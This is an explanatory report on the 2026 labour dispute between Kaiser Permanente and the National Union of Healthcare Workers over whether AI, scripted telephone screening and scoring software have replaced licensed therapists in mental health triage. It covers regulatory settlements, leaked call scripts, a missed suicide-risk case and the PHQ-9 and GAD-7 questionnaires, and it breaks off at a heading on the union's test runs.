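# The dispute between Kaiser Permanente and its therapists' union over AI in mental health care

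## The March 2026 strike, the union's claim and Kaiser's denial

On 18 March 2026 about 2,400 mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California went on strike for a day. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), accused Kaiser of using artificial intelligence to replace the work of therapists. Kaiser called the accusation false. The two sides were negotiating a labour contract at the time, and the dispute over AI overlapped with older ones about waiting times, workloads and layoffs.

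Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit health organisation based in Oakland that both insures and treats its members. Its insurance arm, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, has about nine million members in California. In Northern California, it provides their care mainly through a doctors' organisation, The Permanente Medical Group. Members ordinarily get no reimbursement for treatment outside this system, so a shortage of therapists inside it can affect them more severely than people with other insurance, as the health policy scholar Mark Peterson pointed out in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente Back in the Hot Seat Over Mental Health Care*.

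NUHW has 19,000 members in California and Hawaii, including more than 4,700 mental health professionals at Kaiser. The members who struck in March are psychologists, social workers and other therapists in the Bay Area, the Central Valley and the Sacramento region. Kaiser has about 4.6 million patients in those regions, but only some of them use mental health care in any given year.

### Waiting times and the earlier settlements

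Regulators had been pressing Kaiser over access to mental health care for more than a decade. California fined it $4 million in 2013, partly for failing to reduce waiting times. On 15 August 2022, NUHW's members in Northern California began a ten-week strike. A week into the strike, the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates health plans, began investigating whether patients were still getting appointments on time. State law requires a plan to offer a first appointment within 10 business days of a request, even during a strike.

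The DMHC found that Kaiser had cancelled appointments and in many cases missed the legal time limits. A broader inquiry, which the department opened in May 2022 after complaints rose 20%, found other failings, including weak oversight of the medical groups that treat Kaiser's members. Kaiser settled with the regulator in October 2023, as described in the California Department of Managed Health Care's *DMHC, Kaiser Permanente Reach Settlement Agreement to Transform Plan's Behavioral Health Care* (2023). It agreed to pay a $50 million fine, the largest the department had ever levied on a health plan, and to hire an outside consultant. It also pledged $150 million over five years for programmes to improve mental health care for Californians in general, beyond what it already owed its own members.

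Kaiser reached a settlement with the US Department of Labor on 10 February 2026, five weeks before the strike. The department, which oversees employer health plans, had alleged that Kaiser kept too few mental health providers and used patients' answers to questionnaires to improperly deny them care. Kaiser agreed to reimburse members at least $28.3 million for treatment they had sought elsewhere. It also agreed to pay a penalty of $2.8 million, which the department set at a tenth of the reimbursement instead of the usual fifth. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Kaiser acknowledged that it had at times failed to oversee the medical groups properly and agreed to file quarterly reports for two years.

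In announcing the strike, NUHW wrote that Kaiser "is paying over $230 million in mental health penalties". That total comes from adding up four sums of different kinds:

| Settlement | Sum | What the money is |
|---|---|---|
| State, October 2023 | $50 million | Fine |
| State, October 2023 | $150 million | Pledged investment over five years |
| Federal, February 2026 | $2.8 million | Penalty |
| Federal, February 2026 | At least $28.3 million | Reimbursement of members |

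Together they come to about $231 million, but only $52.8 million of that is fines or penalties. The union had some precedent for its way of counting, since the DMHC announced the 2023 settlement as a "$200 Million Enforcement Action". Still, KFF Health News reported that Kaiser accounted for more than $54 million of the $55.7 million in mental health fines that the DMHC had imposed on insurers in two decades.

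### A strike over an unfair labor practice

Contract negotiations began in the summer of 2025, and the existing contract expired at the end of September. The union held a strike vote from late January to 21 February 2026, and 92% of voters backed a one-day strike, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser therapists OK 1-day strike*. NUHW announced the result on 23 February, as another union was ending a four-week strike by some 31,000 Kaiser workers in California and Hawaii. The two bargaining teams met again on 12 March but produced no new proposal.

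The strike ran from 6 a.m. on Wednesday 18 March to 6 a.m. the next day, with pickets outside Kaiser medical centres in Oakland, Sacramento, Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa. More than 23,000 registered nurses from the California Nurses Association struck in sympathy for the same 24 hours, and a union of building engineers said it would do the same. Kaiser kept its facilities open and warned that it might postpone some appointments. The figure of 2,400 is the number of workers NUHW represents in the region, and KQED (2026), the San Francisco public broadcaster, more cautiously reported "up to 2,400" strikers.

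NUHW called this an unfair labor practice strike. An unfair labor practice is a breach of federal labor law by an employer or a union, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles such cases. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* classes people who strike for higher pay, shorter hours or better conditions as "economic strikers". Their employer may not dismiss them but may, in some circumstances, hire permanent replacements, and the replaced strikers go onto a preferential hiring list. Workers who strike against an unfair labor practice get their jobs back when the strike ends, barring serious misconduct, even if the employer has to dismiss the people it hired in the meantime. The NLRB's *Right to strike and picket* says the workers need only have been protesting against the unfair practice "in whole or in part". An employer has little chance to hire permanent replacements in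 a single day, so the extra protection mattered less in March than it would in a strike as long as that of 2022.

It also depends on whether the employer committed the unfair labor practice, which a charge does not establish. A charge is an allegation that a worker, a union or an employer files with the Board. Board agents then gather evidence, and a regional director decides whether the charge has merit, typically within 7 to 14 weeks, according to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*. If it does, the Board tries to get the parties to settle. The Board issues a complaint only if they don't, and the complaint leads to a hearing before a judge. More than half of all charges are withdrawn or dismissed, according to the NLRB's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges Filed Each Year*.

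The charge behind the March strike concerned triage, the first assessment of a patient. NUHW alleged that Kaiser had overhauled its triage system without first bargaining over the change. An employer could commit that offence by reorganising work without any new software, so a ruling in the union's favour would establish that Kaiser had a duty to bargain, but not whether it uses AI to assess patients.

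### The claim and the denial

NUHW wrote in its strike notice that Kaiser was "using A.I. to replace the work of therapists" and lowering the quality of care. According to the notice, most patients seeking help now got a set of yes-or-no questions, and telephone operators and "artificial intelligence" determined what happened to them next.

When NUHW announced the nurses' sympathy strike, it described the system in more detail and changed "most patients" to "many patients". It said that when patients telephone, an operator reads out a script and decides what kind of appointment they should have. When they go online, they fill in a questionnaire and "a form of artificial intelligence" makes the decision. Carolyn Staehle, a therapist in San Francisco, said in the same release that Kaiser's executives denied using AI for such decisions but "won't say what technology is underpinning the online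 questionnaires". By her account, the union did not know what kind of software it was objecting to, but her complaint was that no human made the decision, whatever Kaiser called the technology.

NUHW also claimed that Kaiser was preparing "to replace therapists themselves". Its main evidence was that Kaiser had refused in bargaining to include a clause from its Southern California contract under which new technology is meant to assist therapists, not replace them.

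Kaiser answered two days before the strike, in a message to its Northern California mental health staff. "AI does not replace human assessment. It does not make care decisions," Kaiser Permanente (2026) wrote. It called the idea that it intended to replace its clinicians with AI "categorically untrue" and described AI tools as a way to give clinicians more time for patients. In support, Kaiser said that its number of licensed mental health clinicians in the region had grown 25% over five years and that it had never had a reduction in force among them.

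These staffing figures help show whether Kaiser is getting rid of therapists, but not who or what screens new patients, because an employer can hire more therapists and still take screening away from them. Kaiser's statement about human assessment also leaves much of the union's complaint unanswered. NUHW objects that the telephone operators who read from a script are not licensed to assess anyone, and Kaiser's statement can be true of all those calls because the operators are human. The statement does contradict the union's allegation about the online questionnaire, which is that software decides by itself.

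### What "replace" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the verb, which covered three separate claims in March.

AI may take over part of a therapist's work, and the usual example is writing up notes. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described documentation as a clear positive use of AI. A therapist can lose a task and keep her job, and the task need not go to AI. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker who joined the strike, worked in triage at Kaiser from 2019 until May 2025, when Kaiser moved her to other duties. She told NPR that the screening licensed clinicians like her used to do in 10 to 15 minutes now falls to "unlicensed lay operators following a script" or to an E-Visit, Kaiser's online questionnaire service. By her account, the immediate replacements on the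 telephone were cheaper workers, but she and her colleagues feared that the change was clearing the way for AI.

It would be more serious for AI to make care decisions, because a program's output would then determine how soon a patient is seen and by whom, with no clinician weighing the case. Whether this happens depends on the workflow, such as whether a clinician reads the patient's answers before Kaiser offers an appointment. It also depends on what counts as a care decision, which Kaiser's message did not explain. Booking someone a routine appointment instead of an urgent one could be considered either scheduling or a clinical judgement.

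The claim that therapists will lose their jobs was a prediction. Kaiser was not using AI for therapy in March, according to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*. The union feared that the technology would become good enough for the company to want to use it. Marcucci-Morris told KQED that many members expected a shift "into full-blown therapy" by chatbot. Wright had not yet seen AI replace any job in mental health care. Kaiser's record of never having cut its clinicians is some evidence against the prediction, but the company could change its policy, and what a future contract would allow matters more than past headcounts.

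### Triage, questionnaires and the line between a rule and a model

Most of the dispute over care decisions is about triage, which determines what kind of care a patient needs and how urgently. According to NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025), the licensed therapist who took a call under the old system could give the patient an urgent or non-urgent appointment, refer them to a specialty clinic, or send them straight to an emergency room. A mistake can leave somebody at risk of suicide waiting for weeks. The union says Kaiser moved away from licensed triage in 2024, and by March 2026 the DMHC was investigating the union's complaint that the new system breaks state law.

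Mental health services often use two short standard questionnaires at this stage. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep, and the last asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 has seven questions about symptoms of anxiety. Patients report how often each problem has occurred over the past two weeks, and their answers add up to a severity score. Neither score is a diagnosis. A clinician can read it alongside everything else the patient has said, or a computer can act on it directly.

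If a computer does act on it, the program may follow a fixed rule or use a trained model. A fixed rule is a set of instructions that people have written out in full beforehand. One common form is the branching script, in which a "yes" to a question about suicidal thoughts might lead to an immediate transfer and a "no" to the next question. Another is the score threshold, in which the program adds up the answers and offers an earlier appointment to anyone above a certain total. A person who has the rule can work out by hand what it will do with a given set of answers, and can trace a bad result to the line that caused it.

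Developers train a model on a large number of past cases, such as patients' answers paired with the decisions clinicians reached. The software adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to those decisions. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and inspecting the numbers seldom explains why the model rated one patient urgent and not another, so developers have to find its errors by testing it on new cases.

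The two sides' March statements on this point could both be accurate, because many people use "AI" only for trained models while others use it for any automated decision. If the online questionnaire runs on a score threshold, Kaiser can truthfully deny that AI makes the decision even though, as the union objects, no human makes it. NUHW later complained to state regulators that Kaiser screened patients through "a digital, automated algorithm", a phrase that could describe either a trained model or a score threshold, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

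A simple rule can also do harm, as in one case covered by the federal settlement of February 2026. Kaiser's providers had been using a "behavioral health index", a single score that combines a patient's answers about well-being, depression, anxiety and daily functioning. Kaiser acknowledged that its monitoring had been too weak, so that providers "may have been permitted to rely on" these scores in setting the level of care. Investigators obtained their documents from Kaiser between October 2022 and October 2023, before the triage change the union complains about, so the admission is not evidence about the current questionnaire. The settlement bars Kaiser from letting providers use the score as the sole basis for deciding how much care a patient gets or for how long, whether a person or a program calculates it.

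## Telephone screening by unlicensed staff

In Kaiser's telephone screening in Northern California, an employee reads out a short list of questions and books an appointment by applying a simple, fixed rule to the answers. The fullest public description comes from a complaint that the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025) sent to the DMHC on 17 July 2025.

The union wrote the complaint to persuade a regulator to intervene, and Kaiser rejects its central charge that unlicensed staff are assessing patients. But NUHW also included material from inside Kaiser: photographs of call scripts leaked by whistleblowers, a diagram of how calls move through the system and a manager's message to staff. This material is good evidence of how Kaiser set up the system, but much weaker evidence of how often it goes wrong.

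### Triage by licensed clinicians

Until 2024, a licensed therapist took the first call. In many parts of Northern California, Kaiser hired psychologists, clinical social workers and family therapists for this work, gave them the title "Triage Clinician" and treated their teams as a specialty within the psychiatry department. In smaller areas, therapists combined telephone triage with emergency psychiatric work in hospitals. A new triage therapist spent four weeks listening to an experienced colleague take calls and then took calls while the colleague listened. According to the union, becoming fully competent took about a year.

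A call typically lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, asked about the risk of self-harm or violence, made a preliminary diagnosis and decided what should happen next. Patients in crisis went to an emergency room. Those at risk but not in crisis got an urgent appointment within 48 hours, and those who could wait got a routine one within 10 business days. The clinician could also refer a patient to a specialty department, such as addiction medicine, or to the external provider network of outside companies and therapists. The clinician ended the call by explaining how Kaiser's system worked and what the patient should expect.

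NUHW supports this arrangement by arguing that a clinician can draw on more than a caller's literal answers. A therapist may notice a flat tone of voice or unusually slow speech and ask another question. This is especially important with children, who rarely tell their parents that they are thinking of suicide. A parent may not think to mention that a teenager has started sleeping all day or has dropped her friends, so a triage clinician would ask about sleep, appetite and changes in behaviour.

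This describes how the old system was supposed to work, and NUHW offered no figures on how often its clinicians misjudged a call. Licensed clinicians were still doing triage in Northern California in May 2022, when the DMHC opened its broad inquiry into Kaiser's mental health care after a rise in complaints. Long waits under the new system therefore do not by themselves show that the change in triage caused them.

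### The system since January 2024

A member who calls a local Kaiser clinic for mental health care now reaches a central line named "One Mental Health", where a telephone service representative answers. These representatives work from home for Kaiser's appointment and advice call centre, and the job requires only a high school diploma. At first they took calls only from new patients. In February 2025 Kaiser began sending them calls from returning patients too, which local receptionists had handled until then.

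The representative follows a branching script and asks each caller one to four questions. The call typically lasts less than three minutes. The first question in the adult script is whether the caller has had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, now or in the last five days. The script also covers anxiety and depression. If the caller names either as a concern, the representative asks questions from the PHQ-9 about symptoms over the past two weeks. One version includes a question about hearing voices that tell the caller to hurt somebody, which therapists described to the union as a screen for psychosis.

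For patients under 18, the representative questions a parent. The script covers thoughts of suicide, self-harm and violence towards others in the past two weeks, and any abuse or harm in the past 30 days.

The representative enters the answers in the patient's medical record and then sends the caller down one of several routes:

| Route | What leads there | When a licensed clinician first speaks to the patient |
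|---|---|---|
| Regional Triage Center | A "yes" to thoughts of harming oneself or others | Immediately, by transfer of the call |
| Urgent appointment (since April 2025) | Signs of risk without an immediate crisis | Within 48 hours |
| Routine intake appointment | No sign of urgent need | Within 10 business days |
| External provider network | Mild to moderate symptoms | At the first appointment with the outside provider |
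| ADAPT, a short Kaiser therapy programme | Mild to moderate symptoms | At the first appointment in the programme |

Representatives can also book callers into health education classes or send them to addiction medicine. Therapists told the union that no licensed clinician reviews or co-signs these decisions.

Kaiser still has licensed staff do triage, but callers now reach them immediately only if they give certain answers to screening questions. Other callers must wait for an appointment before anyone qualified hears about their symptoms.

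NUHW's most direct evidence from Kaiser's management concerns the urgent route. Mary Pacheco, a manager in the psychiatry department in Oakland, told staff in a message that representatives could book urgent appointments themselves if patients said they were "feeling worse" or "specifically request[ed] an urgent appointment". Therapists who handle these appointments confirmed to the union that this happens. The message shows that unlicensed staff can decide how soon a patient is seen, at least in Oakland. It is less clear that they exercise clinical judgement in doing so, because Pacheco's instruction only requires them to recognise a request. NUHW objects that nobody qualified has checked whether the caller will be safe for the next two days.

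Representatives need to know more about a caller before choosing one of the routes for mild to moderate symptoms. Patients with suicidal thoughts, major depression or severe anxiety are not supposed to go to the external network. ADAPT accepts adults whose depression is mild to moderately severe on the PHQ-9, and it excludes those with an acute risk of suicide or other serious mental illness. A PHQ-9 score takes nine answers, and the representative has asked four questions at most, so the script cannot produce one. Either someone checks eligibility later or the representative is estimating it. Therapists also reported that representatives could book callers directly into a pilot programme for specific phobias, which NUHW compared to a receptionist putting somebody on a 12-week diabetes course after a few questions about symptoms.

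Kaiser does not screen all its patients this way. According to the union, someone who walks into one of its mental health clinics for the first time sees the licensed clinician on duty, although a receptionist there has much the same training as a telephone representative. Members with a physical problem can call an advice nurse. The National Union of Healthcare Workers emphasized this contrast in the press release that accompanied its complaint, *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged*, in which its president, Sophia Mendoza, said that a patient with a sore throat gets a nurse while one with severe depression gets a telephone representative. The comparison makes it harder to defend the script as Kaiser's normal way of handling a first contact, though it does not show that the script is unsafe.

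The union has used different terms for the telephone system. In the body of the July 2025 complaint, it described scripted questions and the people who ask them, but in the press release it wrote that the representatives "use an algorithm". A year later, in a complaint mainly about the online questionnaire, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) called the scripted questions "part of an algorithm" that determines where callers go. The word is accurate, since any fixed procedure for getting from answers to an outcome is an algorithm, even one on paper. But none of the leaked material on the Northern California telephone line suggests the use of a trained model, or even of software that calculates a score.

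### The March 2025 case and the five-day question

On 12 March 2025, a Kaiser therapist in Northern California saw a new member for a routine first appointment. The patient said she had attempted suicide about a month earlier and had called Kaiser for help a week after the attempt. She still had active suicidal thoughts. Within minutes of starting the appointment, the therapist placed her on an involuntary 72-hour psychiatric hold. An ambulance took her to an emergency room, and she was hospitalized the same day.

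The therapist reported the case on an "objection to assignment", a form that NUHW members use to tell management about unsafe conditions. The union received it on 13 March and later interviewed the therapist about the call. According to that interview, the representative followed the adult script and asked about thoughts of self-harm in the last five days. The patient said no. Her attempt had taken place within the previous two weeks, but more than five days before the call. Because of her answer, the representative booked an intake appointment more than a week away, without transferring her to a licensed clinician or telling her to go to an emergency room.

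The therapist wrote on the form that the appointment came "a couple weeks" after the call, while the union's summary of the interview puts it at "more than one week". Either could fall within the 10 business days that state law allows for a routine appointment. Kaiser may therefore have met the routine deadline for a patient who should never have been treated as routine.

The screening failed at the first question. It covered only the past five days, and therapists told the union that no research supports such a short period for detecting suicide risk. It also covered only thoughts, so a caller could answer truthfully without mentioning a recent attempt. Kaiser's script for children avoids both problems because parents are asked about the past two weeks and whether the child has actually hurt themselves. The same wording in the adult script would probably have given this patient reason to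 answer yes, which would have connected her to a clinician immediately.

Nothing else in the system could have caught the mistake. The representative had no instruction to ask about earlier attempts and, as far as the complaint shows, followed the script. Kaiser did not let representatives book urgent appointments until April. No clinician reviewed the answers between the call and the appointment.

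People also conceal suicidal thoughts from therapists, and NUHW cannot show that this patient would have disclosed hers to a licensed clinician. But a triage clinician who took a history would have had 10 or 15 minutes and several ways to raise the subject, including a direct question about past attempts. The patient had, after all, called Kaiser for help a week after trying to end her life, and she told the therapist about the attempt when they met.

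The account of the appointment is fairly strong, because the therapist had first-hand knowledge of it and wrote it down within a day. The therapist was not on the original call, so the union's version of what the patient heard and answered is second-hand. Kaiser can check that version, because representatives record callers' answers in the medical record.

The fault was in a single question and did not involve AI. Kaiser could correct it by rewriting one sentence, but an untrained person would still have to deal with whatever the caller said next.

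### More than 70 reports from therapists

NUHW told the regulator that therapists had reported more than 70 cases since January 2025 in which the new triage system had harmed patients' care. It said these were a sample of what happened every day. In some cases, as in March, the telephone screening had missed high-risk patients, but many involved less dramatic failures.

The most common complaint was that representatives sent patients to the wrong place. For example, they overlooked a caller's addiction and booked a general therapy intake. The patient then waited up to 10 business days to meet a therapist, who recognised the problem and referred them to addiction medicine, where they had to wait again. Other patients with severe symptoms were sent to the external provider network, whose therapists found them too ill to treat and sent them back to Kaiser. Therapists who do intakes said they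 were seeing an unprecedented number of people with eating disorders, psychosis or cognitive disorders who needed a specialist from the start. Patients might have to take time off work and pay for the wasted appointment.

Therapists also objected to the calls themselves. The staff introduce themselves with the title "Mental Health Representative", and many callers take them for therapists. Some callers go well beyond yes-or-no answers and start describing bereavement or abuse to someone with no training in how to respond. Callers also no longer get the practical guidance that triage clinicians used to give, such as how to get started with an outside provider. NUHW argued that losing this guidance is especially harmful in mental health care because a depressed or confused patient may give up.

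The number 70 needs to be treated with care because the union collected the reports while it was in conflict with Kaiser, from members who had an interest in getting the work back. It gave the regulator summaries and offered to make the therapists available, but it did not say how many calls went well. NUHW says the system handles thousands of patients a week. Even at 1,000 a week, there would have been about 28,000 calls between January and mid-July, and 70 reports would amount to one in 400.

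The 70 reports do not give an error rate either, and the real rate could be much higher. A case is counted only if the patient reaches a Kaiser therapist who notices the mistake and reports it. The count would miss patients who gave up after the call, and most of those whose outside therapist coped as best they could. There is also no comparable count from before 2024. Triage clinicians must have made mistakes too, and without knowing how many, it is impossible to tell from the reports whether patients are worse off. The reports are best read as evidence that certain kinds of error occur and of how they happen.

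Several therapists have since given similar accounts publicly. Harimandir Khalsa, one of the remaining triage clinicians at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre, told KQED during the March 2026 strike that representatives had sent patients, some of whom were harming themselves, to outside providers. She said a clinician should have assessed the risk, made a safety plan and found them an earlier appointment. Leemore Federman, a therapist in San Leandro, described acutely ill patients who had waited a month to see her. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the social worker who used to do triage, told CalMatters in July 2026 that the patients she sees, typically about two weeks after their screening, had become much sicker.

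Khalsa gave more detail in August in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026). She takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day, and as many as a third are with people who have already struggled to get appropriate care. She said she had seen delays of weeks and cases in which the screening missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. The article appeared in Capital & Main, a non-profit publication that discloses NUHW as one of its funders.

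These accounts agree with the written complaint, and Khalsa's are especially relevant because she does the job that Kaiser has cut back. The accounts are less independent than the number of articles suggests, because the same few therapists recur in them, and Federman and Marcucci-Morris both help negotiate for the union. Khalsa's callers are also unrepresentative, since people whose first call went smoothly have little reason to speak with her. By 2026 the therapists were usually talking about the whole new system. Marcucci-Morris blamed "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator", and a therapist who meets a patient two weeks later may well not know which of these sent the patient.

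### Southern California: staff with scoring software

Kaiser has used a different system for longer in Southern California, and it relies much more on software. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025) described it in a complaint to the DMHC on 8 April 2025, when its members there had been on strike for almost six months. The union said that Kaiser began replacing licensed therapists on screening calls in 2019, and that it cut the calls to less than five minutes, from between 10 and 15.

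A clerk asks the caller yes-or-no questions about symptoms, past treatment and thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else. The clerk types the answers into a program originally made by Tridiuum, now part of Lucet. The program calculates an acuity score, an estimate of how serious the patient's condition is, which helps the clerk choose the next appointment. The union says that in most cases no clinician reviews the score.

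Kaiser's own documents broadly support this account. On a slide that NUHW reproduced, Kaiser describes "Built in logic and algorithm that identifies acuity range of patient", followed by a prompt for the call-centre agent to book with the right provider. A 75-page training presentation for clerical staff, dated November 2024, instructs them to screen patients with the Lucet tool. Depending on the result, they then offer Rula (an outside therapy company), Lucet, the ADAPT programme or Kaiser's own services.

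Some details in the presentation complicate the union's account. Staff do not use the tool for children aged four or younger, or for anyone who declines it. If the program assigns a patient to ADAPT or an outside provider, the patient can ask to stay with Kaiser's own therapists, and the clerk then records the refused offer and books an internal appointment. The score therefore determines only the first offer, although few callers are likely to know they can refuse it. Staff are instructed to screen patients so that they can offer them the outside companies and ADAPT "before scheduling internally". This suggests that the tool serves partly to spread demand across the available therapists, as well as to find out who is most ill.

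In Northern California, a representative follows a script and books the appointment without a calculated score. In Southern California, the program uses the answers to produce an on-screen recommendation, so the clerk has less to decide. According to the union, Kaiser maintained that its clerks were only asking questions and entering the replies. NUHW responded that, if so, the Lucet algorithm was making the decisions. The argument has some force, since the result depends more on the program when the clerk decides less. Patients in Northern California also fill in a Lucet questionnaire, but they do so between the telephone screening and their first appointment.

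The errors that NUHW reported from Southern California resemble those in the north. Its most serious allegation concerns the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard questionnaire that grades suicidal thoughts from 1 to 5. The union said that Kaiser's system routinely sent people who scored 3 or more, which means active suicidal thoughts, to non-urgent appointments in ADAPT. That programme offers about eight video sessions of 20 to 30 minutes for mild to moderate conditions. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) quotes Zhane Sandoval, who works in ADAPT, as calling it "a frighteningly common occurrence" to meet patients far too ill for the programme. Sandoval was on hunger strike outside a Kaiser hospital that week as part of the labour dispute. The complaint does not say how many such cases there were.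 NUHW also said that patients with eating disorders or post-traumatic stress disorder ended up in programmes that could not treat them, and often learned this only at an hour-long assessment two weeks later.

Kaiser says the program is not AI, and the available evidence fits a fixed scoring rule. NUHW wrote that the Lucet software relies on measures such as the behavioral health index, the same kind of score that figured in the federal settlement of February 2026, and Kaiser has said that the federal case did not involve AI. But Kaiser and Lucet have not explained publicly how the program weighs the answers, so it could still be a trained model. In the evidence on telephone screening, the Southern California program is therefore the closest example of software sorting patients, but it went into use years before the Northern California strike, in a region the strike did not cover.

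### Kaiser's reply and what it has not disclosed

Kaiser gave its most detailed response to the April complaint in an email interview with Maia Anderson of the trade publication Healthcare Brew, reported in *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks*. Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Campini Chambers called the union's allegations "simply false". She said the clerks' role is "strictly administrative" and that they make no assessments or clinical decisions. She said they use the screening questions to direct members to the most suitable and efficient type of appointment, and are trained to bring in clinical staff if a caller needs immediate care. She added that the screening tool uses neither AI nor large language models.

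The union's own evidence supports some of this. The leaked scripts from Northern California instruct representatives to transfer anyone who reports thoughts of self-harm or violence, and the Southern California training presentation reminds staff where to book a patient in crisis. Kaiser evidently has a procedure for emergencies, but the March 2025 case shows that staff can escalate an emergency only if the caller's answers reveal it.

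The two sides disagree more about the rest of the work. Kaiser considers it scheduling and points out that clinicians do not book appointments in any of its other services either. NUHW says that deciding a person can wait 10 days is triage, whoever does it, and that state law restricts what unlicensed staff may do with callers' answers.

Chambers went further in August 2026, when she told Romeo that licensed clinicians make "clinical assessments, triage and treatment decisions". Her statement is consistent with the scripts if triage happens only when a clinician gets involved. By that definition, a caller who says no to the opening question and gets a routine appointment has not yet been triaged, and Kaiser can truthfully say that its clerks do not triage anyone. But Kaiser has not explained who judged that such a caller could safely wait.

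A smaller dispute is whether Kaiser limits the length of calls. Fred Seavey, NUHW's research director, told Anderson that Kaiser instructs clerks to finish within two and a half minutes. Chambers denied that there was any required length and said Kaiser tracks the average only to plan staffing, but she did not give the average. Even if Kaiser sets no target, the union's figure could be right for a typical call, and a short script would explain it.

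Kaiser Permanente (2025) also cited its waiting times in a letter to a legislative committee on 6 May 2025. It wrote that members were getting non-urgent appointments within six days on average, that those with urgent needs could be seen within 48 hours, and that staff were available around the clock for anyone in crisis. Kaiser sent the letter to explain that it would not attend a hearing because of NUHW's part in it, and did not mention telephone screening. An average of six days is well inside the legal limit, but it cannot show whether the right patients are in the urgent group. If a representative booked a patient at serious risk as routine and a therapist saw them on the sixth day, the case would count as a success in these figures.

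Kaiser holds information that could settle much of the argument. It could compare, before and after January 2024, how often patients needed emergency care between their first call and first appointment, or publish how many callers its representatives transfer. NUHW says it has repeatedly asked what work the representatives do and received no answer. Kaiser also refused to give the union the scripts, so it relied on photographs from whistleblowers. Kaiser did not respond when Anderson asked whether the Lucet system saves money, which Seavey thought likely because clerks earn less than therapists. Lucet told Anderson that it does not use generative AI or large language models for clinical decisions. This denial is narrower than Kaiser's because it does not cover older kinds of trained model. Lucet also said it was not a provider in Kaiser's external network, but did not clarify its role. Kaiser's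 training presentation lists Lucet among the options to offer patients.

In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers said Kaiser still had not answered its requests about the telephone system. That month the San Francisco Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's mental health screening, and Kaiser did not attend.

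## The online questionnaire for anxiety and depression

Kaiser members in Northern California can also ask for mental health care without speaking to anyone, through an online service Kaiser calls an E-Visit. The member answers up to fifteen multiple-choice questions about anxiety and depression on Kaiser's website and gets a recommendation within seconds. Kaiser introduced this version in late 2023, shortly before it gave the telephone calls to unlicensed representatives. The questionnaire is a better test than the calls of the union's claim that software decides what care patients get, because there is no employee on the line whose role the two sides can dispute.

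Most of what is publicly known about the questionnaire comes from a complaint that the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) sent to the DMHC and the US Department of Labor on 20 July 2026. The union transcribed the questions and attached screenshots from four times someone had filled them in. Kaiser rejected the union's description of the tool but did not challenge the screenshots in its reported statements.

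### From the warnings to the last question

The member logs in, opens the E-Visit page and picks "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of problems that also includes "Acne". On the next page, Kaiser says that the service is for "non-urgent anxiety and depression concerns only" and that anyone with a medical or psychiatric emergency should call 911 or go to the nearest hospital. It tells people to phone their local mental health clinic instead if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms. It also warns that "treatment decisions are based on your answers" and that inaccurate answers can be harmful.

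Patients have to work out from these warnings whether the questionnaire is suitable for them. NUHW objects that people with psychotic symptoms may be unable to tell that they have them. Patients also have to judge without help whether their changes in mood are "extreme", which is a similar but less severe difficulty.

Members who choose to continue read that their answers will "provide important health information to your doctor" and will go into their medical record. They then confirm that they live in Northern California and are not currently in the care of a therapist or psychiatrist. The questionnaire is therefore only for members seeking to start treatment.

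The questions fill three pages, and all of them concern the past two weeks:

| Page | Depression questions (from the PHQ-9) | Anxiety questions (from the GAD-7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little interest or pleasure; feeling down or hopeless | Feeling nervous or on edge; being unable to control worrying |
| 2 | Sleep; energy; appetite; feeling like a failure; concentration; moving slowly or being restless | None |
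| 3 | None | Worrying about different things; trouble relaxing; restlessness; irritability; fear that something awful might happen |

Kaiser's questionnaire uses all seven questions from the GAD-7 and eight of the nine from the PHQ-9. According to the union, patients cannot add anything in their own words. None of the fifteen questions covers trauma, eating disorders, drug or alcohol use, past treatment, or how long symptoms have lasted.

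Some of the questions also combine opposite symptoms. A patient who cannot sleep and one who sleeps all day give the same answer to the sleep question. Harimandir Khalsa, the Walnut Creek triage clinician, gave Romeo the example of somebody who is not sleeping because of a manic episode. She was criticising self-care apps, but the example also applies to the questionnaire. If such a patient missed the warning about extreme moods, the lost sleep would add points to a depression score, whereas a clinician would probably ask why the patient was not sleeping.

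### Scores and thresholds

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 have the same scoring system. "Not at all" is worth 0 points, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3. Depression and anxiety have separate totals. The maximum score is 27 on the full PHQ-9, 24 on Kaiser's eight-question version and 21 on the GAD-7.

Clinicians and researchers commonly divide the totals into these bands:

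| Severity | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | No such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

A patient who has slept badly and felt tired nearly every day, and has felt low and found it hard to concentrate on several days, would score 3 + 3 + 1 + 1, or 8, which counts as mild depression. If the low mood and poor concentration had occurred on more than half the days, the score would be 10, which counts as moderate depression.

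The National Union of Healthcare Workers emphasizes this sensitivity in its complaint, pointing out that patients who score 9 and 10 fall into different bands although they may be about equally ill. The union says the thresholds are meant to show who may need a closer look, and that professional guidance does not recommend using them alone to choose a treatment. A clinician would also want to know about the patient's safety, psychiatric history, physical health and ability to cope with daily life. The objection is sound in general, but how much it matters here depends on where Kaiser has set its own cutoffs, which the union's tests show only roughly.

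### The union's four test runs
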